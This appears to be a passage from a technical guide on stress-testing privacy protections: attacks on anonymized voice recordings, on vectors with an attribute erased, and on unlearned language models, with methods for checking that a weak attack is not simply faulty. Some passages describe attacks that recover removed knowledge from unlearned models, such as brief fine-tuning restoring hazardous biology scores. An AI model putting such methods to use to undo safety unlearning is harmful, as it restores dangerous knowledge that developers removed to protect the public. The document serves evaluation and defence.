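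The lazy-informed level mostly doesn't apply, because it depends on a difference between enrollment and training data, and a probe that predicts sex has no enrollment step. It applies only if the attribute is an identity that the attacker has to match against known examples.

An informed attacker has the exact transformation. Many erasure methods apply one fixed formula to every vector, with no random choices, so anyone with a copy of the eraser is already informed. How much this helps depends on whether the formula destroys information. For example, suppose the eraser removes one direction u, a vector of length 1, from each vector h:

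h′ = h − (u·h)u.

The number u·h is missing from h′, and knowing u does not let the attacker recover it. The attacker can only estimate it from other information in h′ that correlates with it, and a retrained probe can learn to do the same with enough data. Exact knowledge is therefore most useful when the attribute is hidden rather than removed.

An attacker might instead have pairs of vectors from before and after the erasure, and learn from them how to reverse it. The nearest experiment comes from speech. Champion, Thebaud and colleagues (2021), in *On the Invertibility of a Voice Privacy System Using Embedding Alignment*, attacked the main baseline of the 2020 challenge. They computed speaker vectors from recordings before and after anonymization, and fitted the rotation W that minimized the squared distance ‖AW − B‖² between the rotated original vectors AW and the anonymized vectors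 B. They then applied the reverse rotation to the vectors under attack and checked whether the nearest original vector belonged to the same speaker.

When the attacker made its own pairs by anonymizing its enrollment recordings, it identified the right speaker for about 60% of the vectors. Each sex was tested separately, with 20 speakers, so guessing would be right about 5% of the time. When the researchers fitted the rotation to pairs from the recordings under attack, the figure rose to about 98%.

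The 60% is more informative for an evaluator because a real attacker can make the pairs it requires. An attacker would already need the original recordings to have the pairs behind the 98%, a case that Champion and colleagues call unrealistic and use as an upper limit. The 98% probably also overstates what the anonymized vectors reveal by themselves, because each speaker had one substitute voice, and with 20 speakers and at least 70 dimensions, a rotation can be fitted to match each substitute to its speaker.

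### The levels in unlearning

An ignorant attacker does not know about the unlearning and questions the model as usual, for example with a standard multiple-choice test. A lazy-informed attacker knows about the unlearning and adapts its questions to it, but does not train anything. A semi-informed attacker knows the unlearning method and the subject removed. It can apply the method to another open model, develop an attack on that model, and then use the attack on the target. An informed attacker also has the exact forget set and training settings.

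This comparison is weaker than the one for erasure. A speech attacker can anonymize 100,000 utterances and train on all of them, while an unlearning attacker gets only one practice model from each unlearning run. Before-and-after pairs also serve no purpose, because an attacker who has the model from before unlearning can simply use it. If a developer has already published the original weights, unlearning a later copy doesn't keep the knowledge from anyone who saved them.

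An attacker's access to the weights is separate from what the attacker knows. All four speech attackers receive the same anonymized recordings, so knowledge alone is enough to rank them. In unlearning, access can matter more than knowledge. The attack by Łucki and others, which restored most of a model's score on hazardous biology by training it on a few unrelated samples, required the weights but hardly any knowledge of the unlearning method. An attacker who knows every detail of the method but can only send questions to a hosted model cannot carry out this attack. Each of these two attackers has something the other lacks, so no single scale can rank them. A phrase such as "semi-informed attacker" is therefore incomplete for a language model, and a test report should state knowledge and access separately.

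### A minimum for each kind of release

The minimum should follow from what recipients could plausibly learn during the lifetime of the release, whatever the developer currently keeps secret.

- **Anonymized recordings:** semi-informed. Recipients may be able to obtain the anonymizer, or to send their own recordings through a service that uses it. The minimum should rise to informed if every speaker gets the same substitute voice or the random choices are reproducible.
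- **Erased vectors:** the exact transformation and a supply of labelled erased vectors. A fixed formula has no key that changes from one vector to the next, so a single leak exposes the whole release. The evaluator already has the formula, which makes this level cheap to test. If recipients can run the original network on their own texts, the attacker should also get before-and-after pairs made from other people's texts.
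- **A model behind a query service:** the unlearning method and the subject, with questions only. The operator can restrict access, but it cannot make people forget a method that it or someone else has published.
- **Published weights:** the same knowledge, plus the weights and the freedom to train them further. If the forget set is public, as it is when the developer takes it from a benchmark, the attacker should have it too. The developer can't withdraw the weights if the method or the forget set leaks later, so a result that depends on keeping either one secret may not last.

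## Making the attacker as strong as its knowledge allows

The 2024 VoicePrivacy Challenge tested every entry with the same semi-informed attacker, a single network with fixed training settings. To see how much better an attacker could do with the same knowledge, the organizers then ran a second competition in which entrants built attackers against a fixed set of anonymizers.

### Eleven teams against seven anonymizers

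The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge had seven target systems, made up of three baselines from the organizers (B3, B4 and B5) and four entries that had scored above 40% in 2024 (T8-5, T10-2, T12-5 and T25-1). *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge Evaluation Plan* states that teams received anonymized recordings from each system, a written description, the code where available, and training speech in original and anonymized form. They could add any openly available model or dataset on a list fixed in advance. The data came out in September 2024, and results were due on 5 December. Eleven of the 41 registered teams submitted results.

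The baseline was the standard attacker from 2024, which uses an ECAPA-TDNN, a common network for speaker verification. It takes filterbank features as input, which record how much energy the sound has in each frequency band from moment to moment. *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* reports that the best new attackers cut the baseline's EER by 7 to 18 points, a relative reduction of 25% to 44%.

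The table gives EERs on the evaluation recordings, averaged over women and men. In the middle column, the T8-5 figure comes from *Attacking Voice Anonymization Systems with Augmented Feature and Speaker Identity Difference* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2024), which had the best attack on that system. *DAST* (Arefeen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) lists the other six figures, all from one team. The last column gives the lowest EER from two later studies: *DAST* itself and, for T8-5, *The influence of non-timbral cues in voice anonymisation and evaluation* (Bakari, Le Blouch and colleagues, 2025).

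| System | Standard attacker, 2024 | Best in the Attacker Challenge | Lowest in later work |
|---|---|---|---|
| B3 | 27.32% | 20.51% | 15.67% |
| B4 | 30.26% | 19.56% | 13.81% |
| B5 | 34.34% | 25.51% | 19.22% |
| T8-5 | 41.28% | 24.85% | 22.8% |
| T10-2 | 40.36% | 22.46% | 6.68% |
| T12-5 | 42.75% | 25.63% | 18.89% |
| T25-1 | 42.13% | 27.77% | 20.81% |

All these attackers could train on the anonymizer's output, and none knew its random choices. The results differ between columns because some attackers made better use of what they had.

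T12-5 is B5 plus a step that smooths the pitch of the voice. The smoothing seemed to add eight points of protection against the standard attacker, but the two systems are level against the best attackers in the challenge. Apparently the smoothing made the standard attacker less accurate without removing much of the information a better attacker could use. Even the eight-point gain may be unreliable. When Bakari and colleagues ran the standard attacker themselves, T12-5 scored 33.2%, slightly below B5. They do not explain the difference from the organizers' 42.75%.

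The ranking also changed. Tomashenko and colleagues had named T10-2 the best compromise in the highest privacy class because it preserved words and emotion unusually well. In the last column it protects privacy the least of the seven systems, so a developer relying on the 2024 results could have chosen the worst one.

The organizers' summaries of the outcome are inconsistent. The challenge paper places the best anonymizers above 25%. Tomashenko and colleagues write in their discussion that the four systems first rated above 40% fell to a class that starts at 20%, but in their conclusions they write that the four fell below 20%. The challenge results support the discussion, since the four ended between 22.46% and 27.77%. T12-5, T25-1 and B5 ended above 25%. Later attackers brought T10-2 and T12-5 below 20%.

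### What the stronger attackers changed

Lyu and others built the overall winning attacker from a speaker-verification network already trained to tell ordinary voices apart. They adapted it to each anonymizer with low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. They also gave it features from WavLM, a large network trained on unlabelled speech. Their attacker was the best on every system except T8-5.

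Zhang and colleagues kept the standard network and mainly changed how it compares two vectors. The standard attacker's cosine similarity treats all directions in the vector space alike. Probabilistic linear discriminant analysis, or PLDA, learns from training data which directions vary between speakers and which vary between recordings of one speaker. Its score for two vectors e₁ and e₂ is

s(e₁, e₂) = log p(e₁, e₂ | same speaker) − log p(e₁, e₂ | different speakers).

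On T8-5, averaged over the development and evaluation recordings, PLDA alone cut the EER from 40.76% to 26.96%. Changing only the training data left it at 41.07%, and both changes together gave 26.05%. PLDA probably helps because T8-5 picks one of two very different methods at random for each utterance. Two recordings of one speaker can then differ greatly for reasons unrelated to the speaker, and PLDA can learn to discount such differences. On B3, PLDA alone barely lowered the EER, from 26.28% to 26.06%, and the changes to the training data lowered it slightly more.

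Poor training can also make an attacker look weak. Bakari and colleagues noticed that the standard attacker did not converge properly under the official recipe. They divided its initial learning rate by ten, doubled the number of passes through the data, and started from a network trained on a large collection of celebrity interviews. The EER fell from 40.8% to 35.7% on T10-2 but barely changed on T8-5. Switching to a network built on WavLM lowered the EER much more, from 27.1% to 14.5% on B4.

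Arefeen and colleagues isolated the effect of the input by training similar networks from scratch on the same anonymized speech. On B4, filterbank features gave an EER of 30.26%, WavLM features 18.46%, and the two combined 16.72%. But on T10-2, the combination was slightly worse than WavLM features alone.

They then trained the network in three stages: on ordinary speech, on speech from eight voice-conversion systems, and on speech from the target anonymizer. Voice-converted speech resembles anonymized speech, but none of the eight converters was among the seven targets. After the first two stages, the network had not been trained on any of the target's output, which made it close to a lazy-informed attacker. It still beat the standard semi-informed attacker, with a lower EER on all seven systems.

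Adding the third stage helped further and required little data. With about 10,000 anonymized utterances, a tenth of the usual number, the attacker reached an EER of 13.93% on B4, compared with 13.81% using all of them. On T10-2, unexpectedly, a tenth of the data gave a lower EER than the full set, and skipping the stage still gave 8.30%. Arefeen and colleagues suggest this is because some of the eight converters resemble T10-2. Another possible cause is that the T10-2 training speech did not match its trial recordings, which can make an attack fail.

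### How much the standard attacker improved by 2026

The organizers adopted many of these changes. According to Miao and colleagues, the 2026 standard attacker combines WavLM and filterbank features, is trained on about 9,000 hours of voice-converted speech, and is then fine-tuned on the anonymizer under test. Panariello, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive defense against re-identification attacks on voice anonymization via adversarial perturbation*, give results for both the 2024 and 2026 attackers. B4 drops from 30.26% to 14.33%, and B5 from 34.34% to 21.28%. Both baselines qualified in 2024 for the privacy class that starts at 30%, but under the new attacker B5 reaches only the class that starts at 20%, and B4 the class that starts at 10%.

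The way speakers are paired for comparison also changed. The 2024 evaluation compared women only with women and men only with men, and the organizers averaged the two EERs. The 2026 evaluation pools all pairs, and 20,154 of its 40,807 different-speaker pairs consist of a woman and a man. If an anonymized voice still contains some information about the speaker's sex, the attacker can easily reject many of these pairs. That would lower the EER even if the attacker were no better at recognizing individuals.

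The mixed pairs probably explain little of the drop. Arefeen and colleagues kept the 2024 pairs and, with an attacker of nearly the same design, reached 13.81% on B4 and 19.22% on B5. The WavLM attacker of Bakari and colleagues reached 14.5% and 22.5% on the same kind of pairs. Neither attacker is identical to the 2026 one, so measuring the effect directly would require running the 2026 attacker on the same-sex pairs alone.

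Panariello and colleagues propose a defence that raises an attacker's EER without changing the released trial recordings. They add faint noise to the ordinary recordings that an attacker would use for enrollment, such as videos on social media. The noise is tuned so that the anonymizer garbles those recordings when the attacker runs them through it. On B4, the defence raises the 2026 attacker's EER from 14.33% to 44.51%, but the EER returns to 14.33% if the attacker finds unprotected recordings of the same person. An evaluator should therefore supply clean enrollment recordings unless the developer controls every recording of the speaker.

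### Rhythm, accent and pitch

Most anonymizers replace little besides the speaker's encoding, so traces of identity in the other encodings can survive. B3, for example, multiplies the pitch and energy of each speech sound by a random factor between 0.6 and 1.4 but keeps its original duration. In *Exploiting Context-dependent Duration Features for Voice Anonymization Attack Systems*, Tomashenko, Vincent and Tommasi (2025) build attacks that use these durations, representing a speaker by how long the person holds each sound in its context.

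Two baselines in the multilingual part of the 2026 challenge indicate how much these channels can carry. BM2 passes on the durations, along with modified pitch and energy. BM3 is almost the same system, but its synthesizer estimates all three from the transcript. Averaged over French, Spanish, English and German, the EER is 11.81% for BM2 and 40.54% for BM3. BM3 preserves emotion less well, but the difference is small, since a recognizer identifies emotion no better than chance in BM3's output and only slightly better in BM2's.

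BM3's average combines very different EERs, 22.69% in English and above 45% in French, Spanish and German. The attacker learned from converted English speech before the organizers fine-tuned it on each language, so BM3 may look safer in the other three languages partly because the attacker is weaker there.

To train an attacker that relies on such cues, Bakari and colleagues converted over a million utterances to the voices of 99 other people, using a method that keeps the original timing, and trained a network to identify the original speakers. Because the conversion disguised the speakers' usual tone of voice, the network had to rely mostly on rhythm, intonation, accent and speaking style. They tested it as a lazy-informed attacker, without retraining it on the anonymizer's output. Its EER on B4 was 32.0%, compared with 44.5% for a similar network trained on ordinary voices.

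When they retrained both networks on B4's output, the difference disappeared (14.8% and 14.5%). A strong network can apparently find these cues by itself if it trains on the right data. Specialized attackers are still useful when retraining is impossible, and for identifying which part of an anonymizer leaks. They don't yet identify that part clearly, because some of the original tone of voice may have survived the conversion, and Bakari and colleagues say they cannot separate the contributions of rhythm, accent and other cues.

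### Words alone

An anonymizer has to keep the words, so an attacker can use them to help identify the speaker. One entry in the Attacker Challenge trained only on text, but it broke the rules by using a language model that the team had not declared. *VoxATtack* (2025) adds transcripts to an ordinary voice attacker. One branch turns the audio into a vector, another uses the language model BERT to do the same for the transcript, and the network weights each by its estimated reliability for that utterance. The researchers had found earlier that text alone could distinguish speakers in LibriSpeech, the audiobook collection used throughout the challenges. A text model reached a mean EER of 35% on it, and 2% for some speakers.

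Much of the combined attack's improvement came from better use of the audio rather than from the text. On B3, averaged over development and evaluation recordings, the standard attacker had an EER of 26.28% and the challenge winner 22.10%. The *VoxATtack* network reached 21.83% with its text branch removed.

*VoxATtack* attributes the 35% to similar topics. If an audiobook reader's enrollment and trial utterances come from the same book, they may share characters, places and vocabulary, so a text model can identify the reader by matching the book. The result does not show that voices leak, because the text model never receives any audio. It also cannot come from the speaker's habits of expression, because people who record audiobooks read someone else's words.

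It would be wrong to dismiss the result on those grounds. In a real release, such as recorded calls to a clinic, people also return to the same subjects, and they choose their own words. *VoxATtack* mentions filler words such as "um" and phrases such as "well, I mean" as further clues. Audiobooks contain few of these, so the figure for spontaneous speech could be higher or lower than 35%. What the LibriSpeech result does establish is that a score near 50% on this collection cannot mean that nobody can tell who is speaking. T8-1, a 2024 entry that transcribes the speech and reads the transcript aloud in a synthetic voice, had an EER of 49.5% against the standard attacker. It also kept more than 96% of the words correct, so a text attacker should do roughly as well on its output as on the original transcripts. (The Attacker Challenge excluded systems of this type.)

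An evaluator can separate the two sources of leakage by changing the pairs. If every same-speaker pair comes from two unrelated books, and many different-speaker pairs come from the same book, matching topics no longer helps the attacker. Any remaining success is much better evidence of leakage through the voice. This test suits a claim about the voice alone, but a claim about the speaker's identity must still be tested on realistic pairs.

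### A procedure for strengthening the attacker

The evaluator first fixes the attacker's knowledge and access, so that strengthening the attack does not also give the attacker more information. The evaluator then runs a standard attack and varies its learning rate and training length until the attack stops improving. Changing the architecture, pretraining, input features and training data is worthwhile only after this.

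Changing one of these at a time shows which change matters, but it can miss combinations. When Arefeen and colleagues trained on ordinary speech and then on the output of T10-2, the EER was 30.11%, worse than the 24.69% from training on T10-2's output alone. Adding a stage of training on converted speech between the two lowered the EER to 7.04%. An evaluator who had tried only the first combination might have concluded that pretraining was useless.

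After these trials, the evaluator picks the best attacker for each system on development speakers and measures its EER on different speakers. Choosing on the final test data would favour attackers that did well there by chance. Each system needs its own choice because no attacker is strongest on every system. *DAST* has the lowest EER in the table on six systems, but on T8-5 its EER was 25.92%, higher than those of Zhang and colleagues and Bakari and colleagues. The report should also list the failed attacks. If ten attackers were tested on one anonymizer and two on another, the second may look better only because fewer attacks were tried on it.

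The same procedure can be carried over to vectors and language models, though the counterparts below are proposals rather than established practice.

| What to vary | Speaker anonymization | Erased vectors | Unlearned language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and scoring | Several speaker networks; cosine similarity and PLDA | Linear probes, then nonlinear probes of several types and sizes | Retraining all the weights or small added matrices; scoring the chosen answer and the probability of the correct one |
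| Pretraining | A network that already recognizes ordinary or converted voices | A probe first trained on original vectors or on the output of similar erasers | An attack developed on other models after the same unlearning |
| Input features | Filterbanks, WavLM features, durations, transcripts | The full vector, its length, and permitted information such as occupation | Rephrased questions, other languages, internal activations |
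| Training data | Output of the target and of similar systems | More labelled erased vectors, from more varied texts | Retain-set text, related subjects, and public documents on the removed subject |

Pretraining is likely to matter less for vectors than for speech. A speech attacker has to learn from raw sound how voices differ, which takes a lot of data. A probe starts from a vector that a large network has already computed, so a few hundred thousand labelled examples may be enough to train it from scratch. Searching for channels that the attacker ignores is more applicable to vectors than pretraining is. If an eraser meant to remove sex from a biography's vector leaves the vector's length correlated with sex, a probe that first scales every vector to length 1 will miss the leak.

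With published weights, the attacker usually keeps the released network instead of choosing an architecture, because the knowledge may still be in it. The attacker mainly chooses which questions to ask and how to train the network further. Unlike extra anonymized speech, extra documents on the removed subject can supply the knowledge the attacker is looking for, so the reference model needs the same training.

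## Checking that a failed attack is not a faulty one

A bug in a speaker-verification system normally makes it recognize fewer people, so its developer notices and looks for the cause. When the same system serves as the attacker in a privacy test, the bug raises the equal error rate (EER) and makes the anonymizer look better. The anonymizer's developer usually runs the attack too, so the person best placed to find the bug has little reason to look for it. In *The Risks and Detection of Overestimated Privacy Protection in Voice Anonymisation*, Panariello, Meyer and colleagues (2025) point out that unsuitable training data or a design oversight can easily produce a high error rate by accident.

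Challenge organizers can keep entrants from weakening the attack on purpose. In the 2026 challenge, entrants run the attack themselves, but Miao and colleagues forbid changes to the scripts and collect the anonymized audio to verify the scores. The ban on changes also prevents an honest entrant from repairing the attack if it works badly on a particular anonymizer.

### Mismatched training data

Panariello and colleagues took the standard attacker of 2024 and changed only the anonymizer that produced its training data. In the last row of the table, that anonymizer was the system under attack with one module replaced.

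| Attacker trained on | EER on B3 recordings | EER on B4 recordings | EER on B5 recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| B3 output | 27.05% | 44.23% | 44.40% |
| B4 output | 36.99% | 29.82% | 41.67% |
| B5 output | 37.28% | 38.72% | 34.34% |
| Variant of the same system | 28.11% | 35.83% | 43.71% |

An attacker trained on B3's output had an EER of 27% on B3's recordings and 44% on those of the other two systems. (The paper's text gives 44% for the reverse case, B3 recordings attacked by a network trained on another system. Its table has 37% there, and a later passage agrees with the table.)

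An evaluator is more likely to train the attacker on an anonymizer with one wrong module than on an unrelated anonymizer. How much this weakens the attack depends on the module. Replacing the part of B3 that generates the final waveform weakened the attack by one point. Replacing the network that extracts the words in B5 weakened it by more than nine points, about as much as training on a different system altogether.

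Panariello and colleagues also found partial mismatches in published work, for example where the attacker retrained one module of the anonymizer instead of using the developer's copy. They count T8-5 as a mismatch too, because it mixes two methods and a single network cannot match both. That case is arguable, since an attacker can train on the same mixture, and the large improvement from PLDA scoring suggests that much of the standard attacker's weakness came from how it compared vectors. All these papers describe their attacker as semi-informed, so the label does not guarantee a sound test.

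### Learning the wrong voice

The largest reported error was in an anonymizer called C1. Its equal error rate (EER) was 40.80% when the attacker trained on data from C1's own procedure. The EER fell to 10.38% when the attacker instead trained on data that gave each utterance the voice of a randomly chosen person. The recordings under attack were the same in both tests.

C1 computes a speaker vector x for each utterance and applies a fixed function f to it to get the target voice. Two utterances by the same person have similar vectors, x₁ ≈ x₂, so f(x₁) ≈ f(x₂). Each speaker therefore gets nearly the same target voice every time, even though C1 processes every utterance separately.

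Suppose that a speaker called Anna always comes out in voice B in the attacker's training data. The easiest way for the network to label these utterances "Anna" is to recognize voice B, which it can do without learning to detect the faint traces of Anna's own voice. Recognizing voice B doesn't help on the test recordings, because they contain other people and the attacker's retrained copy of f assigns target voices differently from the developer's. If each training utterance gets a random target voice instead, Anna appears in many voices and many speakers share voice B. Only the traces of Anna's own speech then predict her label, so the network has to learn to detect them.

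To check this explanation, Panariello and colleagues built a version of B3 that gives each speaker a fixed target. An attacker trained on fixed-target data had an EER of 44.78%. An attacker trained on ordinary B3 output, which uses a new target for each utterance, did better on the same recordings, with an EER of 27.31%, even though its training data resembled the release less closely. The 2019 anomaly, in which a semi-informed attacker did worse than an ignorant one on fixed targets, probably has the same cause.

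*Differentially Private Speaker Anonymization* (2022) had already measured the effect on another anonymizer. When the released recordings used fixed targets, the EER was 45.90% for an attacker trained on fixed targets and 15.58% for one trained on random targets. When the recordings used random targets, the EERs were 44.32% and 14.62%, respectively. Changing the attacker's training targets therefore changed the EER by about 30 points, while changing the targets in the release changed it by less than 2.

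This is why Tomashenko and colleagues trained the 2022 attacker on random targets. The 2026 rules require a fresh random number for each utterance only if the anonymizer uses random numbers. A fixed function like C1's seems to comply, so the rules do not exclude this fault.

Using random targets does not completely remove information about the target voice from the attacker's speaker vectors. In *Improving the Speaker Anonymization Evaluation's Robustness to Target Speakers with Adversarial Learning*, Franzreb, Das and colleagues (2025) attached a second classifier to these vectors to test whether it could identify the target. On an anonymizer called private kNN-VC, it misidentified the target in only 3.9% of held-out utterances, while the ordinary classifier misidentified the original speaker in 90.4%. The comparison is uneven because there were 100 possible targets and 921 speakers. Training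 the attacker to discard information about the target lowered the EER on B5 from 17.4% to 13.9% when targets had the same sex as the speaker, but gave no improvement when targets were fully random.

### Comparing held-out data with test data

Panariello and colleagues propose a way to detect such faults without new recordings. The evaluator sets aside 10% of the attacker's training data, taken from the same speakers as the rest. Five of each speaker's held-out utterances serve as enrollment and the others as trials. The evaluator then computes one EER on this held-out data and another on the real test data.

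The EER is always lower on held-out data than on test data, because the network has trained on the speakers in the held-out data. An unusually large difference is a warning sign of a faulty attack. For the attacker trained and tested on B3, the EER was 27% on test data and 11% on held-out data, a relative drop of 60%. When an attacker trained on B3 was tested on B4, the EERs were 44% and 10%, a relative drop of 76%. A straight line fitted to the two EERs for baselines with matched training data shows what difference is usual. Cases like C1 were farthest below this line, and moved closer to it once the attacker had random targets to train on.

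The method finds attackers whose learning did not carry over to the test. It can miss an attacker that learned nothing, because the method relies on a difference in EER between the two sets, and both EERs would be near 50%. The method also assumes that the attackers used for the reference line were sound. The 2026 attacker has much lower EERs on B3 and B4, so those reference cases also overstated protection.

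The line is based on only a few baselines, and the paper sets no limit on how far below it a result may fall. According to the abstract, the method identifies every overestimate in the study, but according to the results section, "nearly all" the mismatched points lie below the line. A large difference can also have a harmless cause. If a speaker's held-out utterances come from the same audiobook as the training ones, the network may recognize the vocabulary, which lowers the held-out EER even when the attack has no fault. A large difference is still a good reason to rebuild the training data and repeat the attack, and a small one rules out only this type of fault.

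### Attacking data that should be easy

A positive control is a case where a working attack must succeed. The simplest one in speech is the original recordings. *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* reports that the 2024 attacker had an EER of 4.6% on them. If the EER is high even on the original recordings, the evaluator should suspect wrong labels, bad enrollment data or a scoring error.

That average combines 8.8% for women with 0.4% for men. An EER of 30% is weaker evidence of protection for women because the attacker was already worse at recognizing them. The attacker's training data may contribute to such differences. *VoxAnon* (2026), which introduces a balanced dataset for these tests, found that the mix of speakers in the training and test data substantially changes how well attackers re-identify particular groups. The control should therefore cover each group separately.

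The German results in the 2026 evaluation plan include a failed control. The attacker had an EER of 11.39% on the original recordings but 1.57% on recordings processed by BM1, one of the baseline anonymizers. Processing a recording without knowing who is speaking cannot add information about the speaker. Someone with the originals could run BM1 on them and reach 1.57%, so 11.39% must reflect a weak attack. The EER was also higher on the originals in French, Spanish and English. This may be because the attacker was pretrained on voice-converted speech and performs worse on ordinary speech.

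Franzreb and colleagues investigated another suspicious ordering of results. On private kNN-VC, the standard 2024 attacker had an EER near 50% when each target had the same sex as the speaker, and a much lower one when the target's sex was random. Keeping the speaker's sex gives the attacker extra information, so the EER should have been lower with same-sex targets. It was near 50% because the attacker's network was too small. Doubling the network's width lowered that EER to 22.4% and 17.0% for two settings of the anonymizer.

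An attacker that succeeds on original recordings may not have learned to handle anonymized ones. The attack on C1 could have passed this control and still failed for the reason above. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences against manipulated inputs, recommends the closer control of attacking the same system with its protective parts removed. For an anonymizer, this could mean keeping the speaker's own encoding and running every other step as usual. A low EER would show that the attacker can handle synthetic audio, but a high EER would be ambiguous because the synthesis itself may have removed the information that identifies the speaker.

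### Planting a weak signal

A planted signal tests whether an attack can find a leak that the evaluator knows is there. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) ran this kind of test on image classifiers that were said to resist adversarial examples. These are inputs altered so slightly that people do not notice, but the classifier's answer changes. The researchers kept most of each network and retrained its last layer so that every test image had at least one successful alteration within the permitted size. They then ran the developer's original attack on the modified network and required it to succeed at least 95% of the time.

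The original attacks failed this test for 11 of 13 published defences. One attack found the planted weakness in only 4% of cases. A coding error had let some layers of the network keep updating during that attack. Fixing the error and giving the attack more steps reduced the defended network's accuracy under attack from 60.15% to at most 1%.

Two flawed evaluations passed the planted test. In one, the developer had given a working attack the wrong labels, a mistake that the test does not reproduce. In the other, random alterations found the planted weakness more than 75% of the time, so passing was little evidence that the attack was sound. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with a weakness that is hard to find, making it easier until the attack succeeds, and then checking that random search does much worse. Four improved attacks failed the test even though they broke the real defences,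 so a successful attack on a real defence still counts if the attack fails the test.

An evaluator could adapt this to erased vectors, though the following version is a proposal. Let the attribute have two equally common values, z = +1 and z = −1. The evaluator picks a random direction v of length 1 and shifts every vector h slightly along it:

h′ = h + δzv.

Suppose the vectors' spread along v is roughly normal, with standard deviation σ, and unrelated to z. A small shift δ then adds about (δ/σ)²/(2 ln 2) bits of information about the attribute. A shift of 0.12 standard deviations adds about 0.01 bits, and the best guess from that direction alone is then right about 55% of the time.

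The evaluator retrains the probe on the shifted vectors and tests it on other shifted vectors. If the probe misses the planted signal, its failure on the real vectors cannot support a claim that less than 0.01 bits remain. If it finds the signal, the test can detect a leak of that size and form, but perhaps not a more complicated one. To test a nonlinear probe, the evaluator should plant a nonlinear signal, such as one that depends on whether two coordinates have the same sign.

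There is no equally simple way to plant a given number of bits in speech. An evaluator could instead mix an increasing share of the speaker's own encoding into the synthesis and check that the EER falls. If the EER stays near 50%, the attacker is missing a leak that the evaluator introduced.

### Attacking data that should be impossible

A negative control is a test that the attack must fail. The evaluator assigns the labels at random and repeats the whole procedure, including training. A probe should score no better than always guessing the most common label. If it scores better, the test is leaking the labels, for example because the same people appear in both the training and test data.

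When shuffling the labels, the evaluator should give all of a person's vectors the same random label. A probe trained on some of those vectors can then recognize the person in the test set and repeat the label, which exposes the overlap between the training and test sets. If every vector gets its own random label, recognizing the person gives no advantage, and the control passes despite the overlap.

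For speaker verification, shuffling the answers to the test pairs checks little more than the scoring code. Speech synthesized from a transcript is a more useful negative control because it contains nothing of the original voice. The standard 2024 attacker had an EER of 48.2% on such speech, close to the 50% expected by chance. *Content Leakage in LibriSpeech and Its Impact on the Privacy Evaluation* reports an EER of 34.8% for an attacker with a larger network. The EER was 7.9% for one speaker, who was reading *The Theory of the Leisure Class*, an 1899 book with distinctive vocabulary.

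The attack was using the words, since its equal error rate (EER) was 32.3% even when its only input was the sequence of speech sounds, without their durations. The baseline for a claim about the voice is therefore about 35% for this attacker and dataset, not 50%. The larger network's EER was 45.9% on recordings of spontaneous conversations, so those recordings are closer to a working negative control for the voice.

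For an unlearned language model, the corresponding control is a model that never had the knowledge. Running the test on that model also shows whether a model can learn the answer from the test itself.

### Learning curves and repeated runs

A learning curve plots the attacker's error as training proceeds. The evaluator should draw one for the training data, one for held-out data from the same people, and one for development data from new people.

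- If the training error never falls, the attacker has learned nothing. The attribute may be absent, or the network may be too small or its learning rate wrong. A planted signal can help to tell these apart.
- If the error falls on training data but not on held-out data, the attacker is memorizing individual examples and probably needs more data or a simpler network.
- If it falls on held-out data but not for new people, the attacker may have learned cues that do not carry over, such as fixed target voices.
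- If the error for new people is still falling when training stops, the attack is unfinished, and the measured EER is too high.

Training also depends on random choices, such as the network's starting weights, so the evaluator should repeat it with several seeds. Franzreb and colleagues used three. For private kNN-VC with random targets, their new attacker had an EER of 19.4% with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, compared with 19.1% and 0.5 points for the old one, so there is no evidence that either is better. On B5, the new attacker lowered the EER from 17.4% to 13.9%, a much larger difference than the spread across seeds. If one seed gives a far lower EER than the rest, most runs are probably training badly, and their average would overstate the protection.

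An attack can give consistent results across runs and still be faulty. In *Differentially Private Speaker Anonymization*, the attacker trained on fixed targets had the same fault in all five runs, which used different random choices of target voices. Its equal error rate (EER) was 45.90%, with a spread of only 1.86 points.

### Noise in the attacker's reference recordings

The noise defence that Panariello and colleagues proposed in October 2026 is designed to make the attack fail. It alters the speaker's ordinary recordings, which the attacker needs for enrollment, but not the released trial recordings. Even so, it raised the 2026 attacker's EER on B4 from 14.33% to as much as 45.14%.

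B4 converts speech into a sequence of discrete units that represent its content. The defender adjusts the noise until 95% of the units change or 700 rounds have passed. The protected recording stays clear to a listener, but when the attacker runs it through B4, the output is largely unintelligible. Comparing that output with a trial recording gives an unreliable score, whichever verification network the attacker uses. The 45.14% EER is for noise of unlimited strength. That noise also raised a speech recognizer's word error rate on the protected recordings from 1.85% to 29.58%. When the noise strength was limited, the EER was 44.51% and the word error rate was 7.01%.

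The defence leaves the trial recordings unchanged, so they hold the same information about the speaker as before. It changes only the attacker's resources. The result supports the claim that the defence resists an attacker who has only protected recordings of the speaker and does not clean them. This can protect someone who controls every recording of their own voice, but it fails once the attacker finds an old video, a recorded phone call or a clip that a friend posted.

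The attacker can also try to remove the noise. Two methods lowered the EER on B4 to 20–22%. A third, DAP, which uses a model trained on speech with this kind of noise, almost completely undid the defence whenever the noise was limited. Panariello and colleagues reply that cleaning still takes computing power and argue that switching to a different anonymizer would not help the attacker, citing the mismatch experiments of 2025. But those experiments changed the attacker's training data, not its enrollment recordings, and replacing one module sometimes weakened the attack by only a point. An evaluator should therefore try a close variant of B4 that the noise was not designed to disrupt.

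*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) examines Fawkes and LowKey, two tools that alter photos before people post them so that face recognition systems learn the wrong features. An altered photo has to fool every future system, including those built with techniques that did not exist when the person posted it. As with protected voice recordings, an attacker who has saved the photos can wait for a better system, and the person can no longer change the saved copies.

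## Testing erased vectors with linear classifiers

A developer can use a formula to erase an attribute from vectors and prove that linear probes can't recover it. But the proof covers only the data used to compute the formula, and only some ways of scoring a probe, so an evaluator still has to test the vectors that people will receive.

### From repeated projection to a formula

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). The developer trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute, then removes the direction of its weights θ from every vector h, as in the earlier one-direction eraser. That classifier now gives every vector the same score. A new classifier trained on the projected vectors can often still predict the attribute, so the developer repeats the two steps until new classifiers do no better than guessing.

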